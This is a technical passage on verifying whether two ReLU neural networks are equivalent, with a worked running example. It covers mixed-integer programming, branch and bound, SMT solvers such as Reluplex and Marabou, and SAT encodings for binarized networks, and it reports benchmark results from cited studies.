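R and T_1 have the same coefficients on both cells between 0 and 2, so they are exactly equivalent on that region. The test by points gives the same answer. In the cell from 0 to 1, both networks output 0.25 at x = 0.25 and 0.75 at x = 0.75, and two points are enough when the networks have one input. One point would not be enough. For example, T_0.9 agrees with R at x = 1 but outputs 0.55 instead of 0.5 at x = 0.5.

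T_1 is exactly equivalent to R on the region from 0 to 2, but not on the region from −1 to 2, because at x = −1 R outputs 0 and T_1 outputs −1. T_1 can safely replace R if x is a length that cannot be negative, but not if a badly calibrated sensor could report −0.1. (The extra ReLU in Zhang and Bölcskei's network turns the −1 into 0, so that network agrees with R everywhere.) For every negative x, R and T_1 both choose the second class, so the difference in their outputs there does not affect someone who needs only the class.

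This result follows from where the slopes change. R has breakpoints at 0 and 1, while T_1 has one only at 1. Functions that are equal on a region have the same breakpoints in its interior, so R and T_1 are not equivalent on any region with 0 in its interior. Grillo and Montúfar use a general version of this fact, that the changes of slope across the borders determine a continuous piecewise linear function up to the addition of one affine function. So if two networks agree on one cell and their slopes change by the same amounts at the same borders, they agree everywhere.

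### Decision structures

One way to implement the test is to store each network's affine pieces in a decision structure. Each inner node tests whether an affine expression in the input is positive, and each leaf holds the affine function that applies to the inputs that reach it. Subtracting the structure for T from the one for R gives a structure for the difference between the networks. They are exactly equivalent on the region if the function at each leaf is zero for every input in the region that reaches that leaf.

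For R and T_1, the difference structure first tests whether x > 0. If x ≤ 0, the first outputs differ by R − T_1 = −x. If x > 0, it tests whether x − 1 > 0, which also determines the state of T_1's neuron, but the difference is 0 either way. The second test can therefore be removed, leaving only the first. The structure thus describes every input on which the networks disagree, and by how much, whereas a solver might return only one counterexample.

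Schlüter and colleagues built such structures, called typed affine decision structures (TADS), and used them to check network equivalence, according to *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (Böing, Howar and colleagues, 2022). They built the structures by symbolic execution, a software-testing technique that runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and follows each branch that some input could take. A ReLU network is a simple program for this purpose, since each ReLU is one "if" statement.

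Böing and colleagues also use symbolic execution but keep a list of the feasible paths, each of which corresponds to one activation pattern. For an equivalence query on a network with 38 ReLUs, finding the paths took 15 hours on a server with 72 processors, and checking the property on all of them took another 5 minutes and 25 seconds. MathSAT, a general-purpose solver, took 43 minutes for the same query without the list. Building the list is therefore much slower for a single query, but the paths don't depend on the property, so the same list can be reused for exact equivalence, several values of epsilon and top-1 equivalence. If every query took as long as this one, the list would start to save time at about the 24th query.

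## Deciding equivalence by mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming decides equivalence without listing the cells first. Each unstable neuron gets a binary variable, 1 for on and 0 for off, and a general-purpose solver searches over these variables and the inputs together. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake developed the technique in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) to test robustness, meaning whether a small change to an image can change its class. Other groups published similar encodings around the same time, and Kleine Büning and colleagues adapted one of them to pairs of networks in 2020.

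The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on every pre-activation in R and T over the input region.
2. Write each stable neuron as a linear equation, and each unstable neuron as four inequalities with one binary variable.
3. Use the same input variables for both networks.
4. Add the property, as a quantity to maximize or as a constraint that only a counterexample satisfies.

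### Bounding the neurons

Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to bound a neuron. It finds the lower limit of a pre-activation by multiplying each positive weight by its input's lower limit and each negative weight by its input's upper limit, then summing the products and adding the bias. Swapping the input limits gives the upper limit. In the running example, this gives bounds of −1 and 1 for both x − 1 and 1 − x, so both neurons are unstable.

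On a box these limits are exact for the first hidden layer, but in later layers they can be too wide. Suppose a second-layer neuron had the pre-activation

1.5 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x).

Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the neuron's input between −0.5 and 1.5, and the neuron looks unstable. But the two ReLUs sum to |x − 1|, which never exceeds 1 on the region. The input's true range is therefore 0.5 to 1.5, so the neuron is always on.

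A linear program that covers all the earlier layers gives tighter limits but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. Once a neuron's sign is known, it needs no binary variable, and tighter limits would not improve its encoding. Kleine Büning and colleagues also solve small mixed-integer programs that span two layers at a time, and stop each after at most 20 seconds. Stopping early is safe because the solver always has a proven limit on the value it is maximizing, though a tighter one may exist.

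### Encoding a ReLU

Let z be the pre-activation of an unstable neuron, with l ≤ z ≤ u, where l is negative and u positive. Let y be its output and a its binary variable. The four inequalities are

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds anyway. If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ z, so y = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, which holds anyway. The inequalities therefore allow exactly y = ReLU(z), and a can be either 0 or 1 when z = 0.

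This is called the big-M encoding, after the large constant M that many versions use in place of l and u to switch an inequality off. Kleine Büning and colleagues write six inequalities, but two of them, z ≤ u · a and z ≥ l · (1 − a), follow from the other four. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* uses an equivalent form that splits z into a positive and a negative part.

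In the running example, ReLU(x) is stable and equals x. Write p for ReLU(x − 1) in R, with binary variable a, and q for ReLU(1 − x) in T_0.9, with binary variable b. Since l = −1 and u = 1 for both, the program contains

p ≥ 0, p ≥ x − 1, p ≤ a, p ≤ x − a

q ≥ 0, q ≥ 1 − x, q ≤ b, q ≤ 2 − x − b

0 ≤ x ≤ 2, with a and b equal to 0 or 1.

The first output of R is x − p and that of T_0.9 is 1 − 0.9q, so T_0.9 exceeds R by

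1 − x + p − 0.9q.

The same x appears in both lines of inequalities. If each network had its own input, the solver could pair T_0.9 at x = 2 with R at x = 0 and report a difference of 1, which would not show whether the networks are equivalent.

### Encoding the property

#### Epsilon-equivalence

For the L-infinity norm, the simplest method is to run the two maximizations per output that decide equivalence on a single cell, but over the whole region. Kleine Büning and colleagues instead put the whole norm into one program, which requires encoding absolute values and a maximum.

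An absolute value needs a binary variable here because the program maximizes it. The inequalities d ≥ v and d ≥ −v are enough to make d equal |v| when the program minimizes d, but they leave d without an upper limit when it maximizes d. One remedy is to write |v| = 2 · ReLU(v) − v and encode the ReLU as above. If the bounds on v fix its sign, the encoding needs no binary variable.

The L1 norm is the sum of these absolute values, so encoding it takes up to one binary variable per output. The alternative is to maximize the sum separately for each combination of signs, but ten outputs have 1,024 combinations.

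Tjeng and colleagues could handle the squares in the L2 norm with a quadratic solver because they were minimizing the change to an image, and minimizing a sum of squares is a comparatively easy (convex) problem. Deciding equivalence requires maximizing a sum of squares, which is not convex and stays difficult even after the state of every neuron is fixed. A linear solver can still settle some L2 questions through the other norms. At the same ε, a proof of equivalence for L1 also holds for L2, and a counterexample for L-infinity is also a counterexample for L2.

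#### Top-1 and top-k equivalence

The single-cell check for top-1 equivalence carries over in the same way, with one program for each ordered pair of classes, so ten classes require 90 programs.

Kleine Büning and colleagues use a single program with binary variables that select the highest output. For R there is one selector s_i per class, exactly one selector equals 1, and the program requires

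r_top = s_1 · R(x)_1 + … + s_m · R(x)_m and r_top ≥ R(x)_i for every i.

The products look nonlinear, but s_i · R(x)_i is 0 when s_i = 0 and R(x)_i when s_i = 1, and linear inequalities like those for a ReLU can express such a choice. The same selectors applied to T's outputs give t_R, the score that T assigns to R's class. For top-k equivalence, k further rows of selectors pick T's k highest outputs in order. The program then maximizes

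d = (the k-th highest output of T) − t_R.

If the maximum is at most 0, R's class is always among T's top k. For k = 1, d cannot be negative, because no output of T exceeds T's highest output, so the networks are equivalent exactly when the maximum is 0.

| Property, for m outputs | Programs | Extra binary variables in each |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, L-infinity, one output and sign at a time | 2m | 0 |
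| Epsilon, L1 | 1 | up to m |
| Top-1, one pair of classes at a time | m(m − 1) | 0 |
| Top-k, with selectors | 1 | (k + 1)m |

The selectors need their own bounds. Interval arithmetic on the sum for r_top would add the upper limits of all the outputs, though only one is selected. For ten outputs between 0 and 1, that gives an upper limit of 10. Kleine Büning and colleagues instead use the fact that the k-th largest of several numbers cannot exceed the k-th largest of their upper limits, which gives a limit of 1.

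Kleine Büning and colleagues exclude inputs on which R's top score is tied, because the solver could otherwise choose whichever tied class makes d larger and report a counterexample on which the deployed networks may agree. Mixed-integer solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so the program requires R's top score to exceed every other score by at least a small positive number τ. It therefore also excludes every input on which R's top score leads by less than τ.

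In the running example, R chooses the second class with a margin of at least τ when x ≤ 0.8 − τ. For these x, the first score of T_0.9 exceeds its second by 0.9x − 0.7, which is at most 0.02 − 0.9τ. With τ = 0.001, the solver finds the counterexample x = 0.799, where the violation is 0.0191. With τ = 0.05, it finds no counterexample and reports equivalence, although the networks disagree for every x between 7/9 and 0.8. A top-1 proof by this method should therefore include the value of τ.

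### Branch and bound

Solvers handle the binary variables by branch and bound. They first solve a relaxation, a linear program in which each binary variable may take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxation allows every solution that the original program allows, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. If the bound is not good enough, the solver picks a binary variable and creates two subproblems, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1. It then repeats the process on each subproblem.

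The solver also records the largest deviation it has found at an actual input. It drops a subproblem if its constraints contradict each other, or if its upper bound is no larger than this record. When no subproblems remain, the record is the true maximum. In the worst case the search visits every activation pattern, but a tight bound can rule out a large group of patterns at once.

For one neuron, the effect of the relaxation is easy to calculate. Multiply y ≤ u · a by −l and y ≤ z − l · (1 − a) by u, and add them. The binary variable cancels, leaving

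y ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l).

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The relaxation fills the triangle between the line and the graph of ReLU. In the running example it allows

p ≤ x/2 and q ≤ 1 − x/2.

(These two inequalities also give p + q ≤ 1, which proves that the second-layer neuron from earlier is always on.)

Before any branching, 1 − x + p − 0.9q is largest when p = x/2 and q is as small as possible. For x ≤ 1 the smallest q is 1 − x, which gives 0.1 + 0.4x. For x ≥ 1 it is 0, which gives 1 − x/2. The maximum is therefore 0.5, at x = 1. The relaxed solution there has a = 0.5, meaning the neuron is half on, and p = 0.5. The true value of ReLU(x − 1) at x = 1 is 0, and the networks agree there.

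Branching on a splits the region at x = 1:

| Subproblem | Inputs | Upper bound on T_0.9 − R | Where | Real difference there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 0.5 | x = 1 | 0 |
| a = 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.1 | x = 0 | 0.1 |
| a = 1 | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 0 | x = 1 | 0 |

When a = 0, p = 0 and the expression is at most 0.1 · (1 − x). When a = 1, p = x − 1 and the expression is −0.9q, which is never positive. The search ends after solving three linear programs.

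The opposite difference, R − T_0.9, has a root bound of 0.45. Splitting at x = 1 fixes whether T's neuron is active, as well as R's, because 1 − x is nonnegative for x ≤ 1 and nonpositive for x ≥ 1. A solver that updates the bounds on 1 − x after branching finds a maximum of 0 on both sides. If it keeps the old bounds of −1 and 1, both subproblems still allow a difference of 0.45 at x = 1, and it must also branch on b.

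The largest deviation in either direction is therefore 0.1, at x = 0, so the strict property fails for ε = 0.1.

#### Maximizing or asking a yes-or-no question

A verifier can also constrain the deviation to be at least ε and search for any solution, instead of maximizing the deviation. Kleine Büning and colleagues prefer to maximize because the result shows how far the networks are from equivalence, whereas a yes-or-no query may return a counterexample that only slightly violates the bound. The maximum also determines for which values of ε the networks are equivalent.

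The yes-or-no question usually takes less work. As Bunel and colleagues explain for verification in general, the search can stop at the first counterexample and drop any subproblem whose bound already excludes one. For the running pair:

- With ε = 0.6, the root bound of 0.5 proves equivalence without branching.
- With ε = 0.2, the root bound is too weak, but one split gives bounds of 0.1 and 0.
- With ε = 0.05, any input up to x = 0.5 is a counterexample, so a few random trials would probably find one.

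Equivalence is hardest to prove when ε is just above the true maximum difference between the networks' outputs. Teuber and colleagues (2021) saw this on pairs of collision-avoidance networks, where the tool by Kleine Büning and colleagues timed out on three of four pairs when ε was 0.05 or less.

The yes-or-no form fits the strict definition of epsilon-equivalence, whose counterexamples have a deviation of at least ε. Under the non-strict definition, a counterexample's deviation must exceed ε. A linear solver cannot handle this strict inequality, so it is easier to maximize the deviation and compare the maximum with ε.

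### Why tight bounds matter

Any true bounds l and u give the same valid solutions, but looser bounds make the triangle larger. If the running example used −10 and 10 for both neurons instead of −1 and 1, the root bound on T_0.9 − R would be 5 instead of 0.5. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (2019), which encodes learned models for planning, notes that such a weak relaxation can slow branch and bound considerably, because the solver uses the relaxation to guide its search.

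Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect by removing one feature of their verifier at a time. The task was to decide whether changing each pixel in an image of a handwritten digit by at most 0.1 could change the class the network assigned to it. The network had 4,804 ReLUs.

| Version | Mean time per image | Mean number of subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.52 s | 1.91 |
| Linear programs for all bounds, without interval arithmetic first | 7.77 s | 1.91 |
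| Bounds computed for all images instead of the small region | 57.96 s | 649.63 |
| The same M for both bounds, the larger of −l and u | 4,598.15 s | 1,279.06 |

In the last version, most of the time went into computing the bounds, because each layer's bounds are found by solving programs that contain the weakened encodings of earlier layers.

Tight bounds also reduce the number of binary variables. In the full verifier, about 121 of the 4,804 neurons were possibly unstable for a typical image. The total number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a query is. A network with the same architecture but different training had about 546 possibly unstable neurons and took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.52. The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,906 were possibly unstable, and took 15 seconds.

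These regions were very small, and far more neurons change state over a whole input domain. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) studied how much a network's output can change anywhere in its domain when the input moves slightly. This requires two copies of the network in one program. They report that exact methods could not handle more than 64 neurons in a day.

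#### Losing the link between the networks

Better bounds on single neurons cannot remove all the looseness. The triangle is the tightest relaxation of one ReLU when only l and u are known, but *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) points out that relaxing every neuron as tightly as possible does not generally give the tightest relaxation of the network. In the running example, both neurons already have the best possible bounds, and the root bound is still five times the true maximum.

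The missing information is how the two neurons depend on each other. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, every real input satisfies

p − q = x − 1.

Adding this equation to the relaxation turns 1 − x + p − 0.9q into q − p + p − 0.9q = 0.1q. Since q is at most 1, the root bound drops from 0.5 to 0.1, which is the exact answer, without any branching.

Wang and colleagues use the same idea when the two networks have matching neurons. They add a variable for the difference between each pair and relax that difference directly. In their small example with three ReLUs, the output could change by at most 0.2 in either direction. Relaxing the two copies separately gave a range of −2.85 to 1.5, which is 10.9 times too wide. With the difference variables, the range was −0.275 to 0.275, or 1.38 times too wide. Their full method scales to more than 5,000 neurons but is incomplete. It would suit a quantized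 or lightly pruned T, whose neurons correspond to those of R, but not a student network with a different structure.

*FormuEvo* (2026) uses language models to search for formulations that solvers can handle faster, and its problems include neural network verification.

### The largest region on which the networks agree

Often no particular region is given, and an engineer wants to know how far around a typical input the two networks agree. Kleine Büning and colleagues turned this into a mixed-integer program. Maximizing the radius subject to equivalence does not work, because the solver looks for one input that satisfies the constraints, and the centre satisfies them at any radius. Instead, their program looks for the counterexample closest to the centre:

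minimize ρ subject to d ≥ v and ‖x − centre‖ ≤ ρ,

where d measures the violation, as before, and v is a small positive threshold. The networks are not equivalent on any region with a radius of at least the optimal ρ.

Below that radius, equivalence is likely but not proved, because the search misses violations smaller than v. For top-1 equivalence of the running pair, with centre 0.5 and v = 0.01, the closest input with 0.9x − 0.7 ≥ 0.01 is about 0.789, so the program returns a radius of 0.289. But the networks' top classes already differ just beyond 7/9, about 0.278 from the centre. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore suggest confirming a slightly smaller radius with the ordinary check for a fixed region.

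#### The 2020 experiments

They tested the method on a classifier for handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 16. The original network had hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLUs and ten outputs. They compressed it either by repeatedly removing another 10 percent of the weights, smallest first, and retraining, or by training small students on its outputs. The students had one hidden layer of 30 or 36 ReLUs, two of 18, or three of 12. The regions were centred on five clusters of training images, with distances measured in the L1 norm. All runs used the commercial solver Gurobi on a computer with a two-core processor.

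For top-1 equivalence, the radius stayed about the same until half of the weights had been removed. With 60 and 70 percent removed, it fell for two clusters but held steady or grew for the other three. With 80 and 90 percent removed, it fell. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest that half of the weights are enough to capture the data's information about these clusters, though the evidence comes from one original network and five regions.

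The students' radii depended on structure as well as size. The network with three layers of 12 ReLUs has as many ReLUs as those with two layers of 18 or one layer of 36, but its radii were sometimes much smaller. It also had the lowest accuracy of the students. Its radii were closer to the others' for top-2 equivalence, so R's choice often remained T's second choice.

A top-1 search took one to 30 minutes. For top-2 equivalence, the solver often reached its three-hour limit and returned only lower and upper bounds on the radius. Students were mostly faster to check than pruned networks because they had fewer ReLUs, and heavily pruned networks were faster than lightly pruned ones. Tjeng and colleagues saw a similar effect in robustness verification. When they set 80 percent of a network's first-layer weights and 25 percent of its second-layer weights to zero, the mean verification time fell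 from 312 to 70 seconds, while the test error rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 percent.

With no restriction on the input, the solver found counterexamples for every pair within a minute. The one that Kleine Büning and colleagues show is not a sensible input for a digit classifier, and they recommend ignoring such cases. Counterexamples closer to the data were more informative. One was within an L1 distance of 13.6 from a cluster centre, which is less than the change of a single pixel from its lowest to its highest value. It looked like a zero to the researchers. The original network classified it correctly, but the network with 20 percent of its weights removed classified it as a six. In another, at a distance of up to 27.2, only the original network was wrong. Equivalence verification counts both cases as failures of T, so someone has to look at the counterexample to decide which network to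 fix.

### Slow discovery of counterexamples

The method is better suited to proving equivalence than to finding counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues (2021) collected 900 inputs on which pairs of networks disagreed, drew a box around each, and gave the tool by Kleine Büning and colleagues two minutes per box to find a counterexample. It found one in 305 of the boxes, and in only 315 when it skipped the lengthy computation of neuron bounds.

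They attribute this to the time the solver needs to find its first feasible solution, meaning values for all the variables that satisfy every constraint, with each binary variable equal to 0 or 1. A solver that treats the program as a general list of inequalities may search for a long time before it finds one. For neural networks, a feasible solution is easy to produce by running both networks on any input and reading off the state of every neuron. Many solvers accept such a solution as a starting point, and if the chosen input is a counterexample, the solver is not needed. In this test, the centre of every box was a counterexample.

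The solving time also depends on the solver. On the digit network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues measured a mean of 3.52 seconds per image with Gurobi, 18.92 with Cbc and 35.78 with GLPK. Cbc and GLPK are open source. GLPK ran out of time on almost 4 percent of the images.

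## Deciding equivalence with SMT and SAT solvers

An SMT solver decides whether any input satisfies a logical formula that encodes the equivalence question. The formula can contain "or" and strict inequalities directly, so it needs neither the binary variables of a mixed-integer program nor bounds on the neurons.

### How the search works

A SAT solver looks for an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes a propositional formula true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver extends the search to formulas built from statements in some theory, such as the inequality x − 1 ≥ 0 in linear arithmetic. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual design, DPLL(T), which pairs a SAT engine with a theory solver. The SAT engine treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and picks a combination that satisfies the formula's "and"s and "or"s. The theory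 solver then checks whether any real numbers satisfy the chosen inequalities together.

If such numbers exist, the formula is satisfiable and the solver returns them as a model. If not, the theory solver returns a set of inequalities that cannot all hold, and the SAT engine avoids every combination that contains them. The search ends when the solver finds a model or no combinations remain.

For an equivalence query, the formula joins four parts by "and":

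1. x lies in the input region.
2. The variables for R have the values that R computes from x.
3. The variables for T have the values that T computes from x.
4. The property fails for these outputs.

For any input in the region, running both networks gives values for all the other variables that satisfy the first three parts. So if the whole formula is unsatisfiable, the fourth part is false for every input in the region, which proves the property. If the solver finds a model, its value of x is a counterexample.

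### Writing the query

Eleftheriadis and colleagues encode each affine layer as a list of equations. For a neuron with pre-activation z and output h, they write

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

The last part of the formula depends on the property:

- Exact equivalence: R(x)_i ≠ T(x)_i for some output i.
- Epsilon-equivalence in L1: |R(x)_1 − T(x)_1| + … + |R(x)_m − T(x)_m| ≥ ε.
- Epsilon-equivalence in L-infinity: |R(x)_i − T(x)_i| ≥ ε for some output i.
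- Top-1 equivalence: R chooses class i and T chooses class k, for some pair of different classes.

Their implementation leaves out L2. It encodes "R chooses class i" by requiring the score of class i to be greater than the score of every class with a lower index and at least as great as the score of every class with a higher index, so the formula breaks ties in favor of the lowest index. Since "for some" is a long "or", one query covers all 90 ordered pairs of ten classes.

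The drawback is that the formula does not restrict h until the SAT engine picks a side of the "or". The relaxation in a mixed-integer program confines h to a triangle from the start, so it can often rule out a large group of cases that a plain SMT search must examine.

### The top-1 query for R and T_0.9

Let r and t be the first scores of R and T_0.9. Both second scores are 0.8, and ReLU(x) equals x on the region, so the query is

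0 ≤ x ≤ 2

r = x − p, and ((x ≥ 1 and p = x − 1) or (x < 1 and p = 0))

t = 1 − 0.9q, and ((x ≤ 1 and q = 1 − x) or (x > 1 and q = 0))

(r < 0.8 and t ≥ 0.8) or (r ≥ 0.8 and t < 0.8).

Each of the three "or"s has two sides, which gives eight combinations. Suppose the SAT engine starts with x ≥ 1 and r < 0.8. The equations give r = x − (x − 1) = 1, which clashes with r < 0.8. T's neuron plays no part in this clash, so the engine can discard both combinations that contain it. The full search has these results:

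| R's neuron | T's neuron | Inputs | R second class, T first | R first class, T second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x = 1 | none, since r = 1 | none, since t = 1 |
| on | off | 1 < x ≤ 2 | none, since r = 1 | none, since t = 1 |
| off | off | none | none | none |
| off | on | 0 ≤ x < 1 | 7/9 ≤ x < 4/5 | none |

In the last row, r = x and t = 0.1 + 0.9x. R chooses the second class when x < 4/5, and T_0.9 chooses the first when 0.1 + 0.9x ≥ 0.8, that is, when x ≥ 7/9. For R to choose the first class and T_0.9 the second, x would have to satisfy both x ≥ 4/5 and x < 7/9, which is impossible.

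The networks therefore disagree exactly between 7/9 and 4/5, and only the endpoints depend on how ties are broken. If ties go to the lower index, the networks disagree at 7/9 but not at 4/5, and the opposite rule reverses this.

A solver that works in rational arithmetic stores 0.9 as 9/10 and gets these endpoints without rounding. It returns a single model, such as x = 7/9, rather than the interval. A user can then add the constraint x < 7/9 and run the query again, and the answer "unsatisfiable" proves that no smaller counterexample exists. SMT solvers use versions of the linear-programming algorithm that handle strict inequalities. In the mixed-integer program, by contrast, a minimum margin of 0.05 hid the whole interval. Testing could easily miss the interval too, because it is 1/45 wide and a hundred random inputs from the region all fall outside it about a third of the time.

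### Where a general-purpose solver stops

Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran their encodings in Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, on a laptop with four cores and 12 GB of memory. Their smallest classifiers took ten bits as input and learned to detect three or more consecutive ones. Each query compared a network with one hidden layer to a separately trained network with two, and had a ten-minute limit. "Cex" in the table means that Z3 found a counterexample.

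| Hidden neurons | Exact | L1, ε = 5 | L-infinity, ε = 10 | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5+5 | cex, 0.04 s | proved, 35 s | proved, 48 s | cex, 0.2 s |
| 20 and 10+10 | cex, 0.08 s | cex, 0.2 s | proved, 157 s | cex, 0.4 s |
| 35 and 15+15 | cex, 0.12 s | proved, 385 s | proved, 531 s | proved, 182 s |
| 50 and 20+20 | cex, 0.19 s | cex, 245 s | timeout | cex, 86 s |
| 100 and 30+30 | cex, 0.35 s | timeout | out of memory | cex, 240 s |
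| 150 and 40+40 | cex, 0.5 s | timeout | out of memory | cex, 450 s |
| 200 and 50+50 | cex, 0.75 s | timeout | out of memory | timeout |
| 300 and 60+60 | cex, 1.13 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |

The largest pair for which Z3 proved any property had 65 hidden neurons in total. If two networks differ by less than 5 in L1, they also differ by less than 10 in L-infinity, so in the first and third rows the L1 proof already settled the L-infinity query. Z3 still took longer on the weaker L-infinity property than on the stronger L1 property. If only genuine bit strings matter as inputs, running both networks on all 1,024 of them would settle every query in the table.

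The pairs of networks that classified 784-pixel images of handwritten digits had 10 to 200 neurons per hidden layer. Z3 found counterexamples to every property within two minutes, except for one top-1 query that ran out of memory. It proved none of the properties for these pairs, so the results show only that counterexamples are easy to find when every pixel can take any value.

The regression test was closer to a real update. The networks imitated a lane-keeping controller and output a steering angle, and the versions compared came from the same training run after 30, 35 and 40 passes through the data. Z3 showed within two seconds for each pair that the networks were not exactly equivalent. It timed out on all three queries with a tolerance of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), which would already be too large to be useful in a car.

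Eleftheriadis and colleagues also ran sanity checks in which they compared much larger networks with themselves. Z3 took about 25 minutes to confirm that a digit classifier with two layers of 2,000 neurons was equivalent to itself, using a formula with 22 million variables. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of weights, which suggests that Z3 detected that the two halves of the formula were identical and hardly had to search.

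A further test on a digit classifier with ten hidden neurons and 7,960 weights and biases supports this explanation. After a small random change to one parameter, Z3 still proved epsilon equivalence at both tolerances in 30 seconds but timed out on top-1 equivalence. After changes to two parameters, it timed out on all three checks. The plain encoding therefore gets almost no benefit from the networks' similarity, although compression and retraining usually produce similar networks.

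### Delaying the case splits

If each of a network's n ReLUs is written as an "or", the SAT engine may have to send 2^n linear problems to the theory solver. Katz and colleagues report that this happens in practice, and that earlier dedicated tools handled only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their solver, Reluplex, moves the ReLUs from the SAT engine into the theory solver. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the key idea as delaying the case splits.

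Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex assigns each variable a value. The values always satisfy the equations but may violate some bounds, and the algorithm repairs these violations one at a time. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can change within its own bounds to bring it back, the constraints contradict each other. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its pre-activation and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to disagree with the ReLU function. It treats each mismatch as another violation, which it can repair by changing either variable.

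For the running pair, Reluplex can look for an input where R chooses the second class and T_0.9 the first. Let p = 0 throughout, so R's first score is x. One possible run, starting with every free variable at 0, is:

| Step | x | q | T_0.9's first score | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | q should equal ReLU(1 − x) = 1 |
| Raise q to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | the score should be at least 0.8 |
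| Lower q to 2/9 | 0 | 2/9 | 0.8 | q should equal 1 |
| Raise x to 7/9 | 7/9 | 2/9 | 0.8 | none |

At x = 7/9, R's first score is below 0.8 and p = 0 is correct, so this input is a counterexample. The run needed three repairs and no case split.

Repairs alone may loop, particularly when no counterexample exists. Reluplex then splits on a ReLU: it assumes the neuron is on or off, and backtracks if that leads to a contradiction. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to convolutional networks, notes that some splits may be needed to guarantee termination, but that many ReLUs never need one.

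Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, about ten times the size that earlier methods could handle. Their implementation used floating-point arithmetic, which is faster than rational arithmetic but not exact.

#### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSoI has since replaced Reluplex as the default procedure. DeepSoI adds up how far each ReLU pair is from being consistent and tries to reduce the total to 0, instead of repairing one pair at a time. When it has to split, it chooses the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total.

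Marabou also makes a split by changing a variable's bounds, without adding an equation. According to Wu and colleagues, this more than halves the running time of its simplex engine. For networks with at most ten inputs, Marabou can divide the input region into parts and solve them in parallel.

Before and during the search, Marabou tightens the bounds on its variables, and this can make splits unnecessary. R and T_1 are a good example. Suppose R chooses the second class and T_1 the first. T_1's first score is 1 − q, so q is at most 0.2. Since q ≥ 1 − x, it follows that x ≥ 0.8, and the pre-activation x − 1 now lies between −0.2 and 1 instead of −1 and 1. The upper edge of the triangle for p becomes p ≤ (x − 0.8)/1.2, so

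r = x − p ≥ (0.2x + 0.8)/1.2 ≥ 0.8,

which contradicts R's choice of the second class. In the opposite case, T_1's first score is below 0.8, so q > 0.2. Its neuron is then on, and x = 1 − q < 0.8. But r is at most x, so R can't choose the first class. Bounds alone thus prove top-1 equivalence on the whole region, though they had to come from the property as well as from the input region.

Neither Reluplex nor Marabou was designed specifically for equivalence. A tool that accepts only one network can check equivalence on the product network, with the property written as constraints on its outputs. Reluplex takes constraints joined by "and", so an "or" in the property either goes to an outer SAT engine or becomes several queries, as in mixed-integer programming. Marabou can also read several networks into one query, and the user can make them share their input variables. In some modes, it can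 produce a proof certificate for an "unsatisfiable" result.

### Binarized networks

If the inputs, weights and activations are all discrete, the arithmetic can be encoded in Boolean logic, so a SAT solver is enough. Narodytska and colleagues showed how to do this for binarized networks.

Take a neuron with n inputs, where every input and every weight is −1 or 1. If k inputs have the same sign as their weights, each of these contributes 1 to the weighted sum and each of the others contributes −1, so the sum is 2k − n. The neuron outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold C, and −1 otherwise. (C absorbs the bias and the batch normalization, a rescaling whose constants are fixed after training.) The threshold may be any real number, but the sum is an integer, so rounding C up changes nothing. The neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when

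k ≥ (C + n)/2.

In one of their examples, the weights are 1 and −1 and the threshold is about −1.27, which rounds up to −1. The condition becomes k ≥ 0.5, so at least one input must match its weight. As a logical formula, the neuron is "a or not b".

With more inputs, the formula has to count. Let c(i, j) be true if at least j of the first i inputs match their weights. Then

c(i, j) = c(i − 1, j) or (input i matches and c(i − 1, j − 1)).

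Without these extra variables, the integer constraints would translate into a very large formula. To compare two networks, Narodytska and colleagues write both as formulas over the same input and add the condition that their output classes differ.

To speed up the search, the formula can be divided into two parts, a generator and a verifier. The generator encodes the first block of layers, and the verifier encodes the remaining layers and the negated property. A SAT solver finds activations that the first block can produce, and a second call checks whether they can lead to a violation. If they can't, the solver extracts a subset of these activations that is enough to rule out a violation. The generator then excludes every candidate containing that subset, which can eliminate many candidates at once. For two networks, a natural division would put the first blocks of both in the generator.

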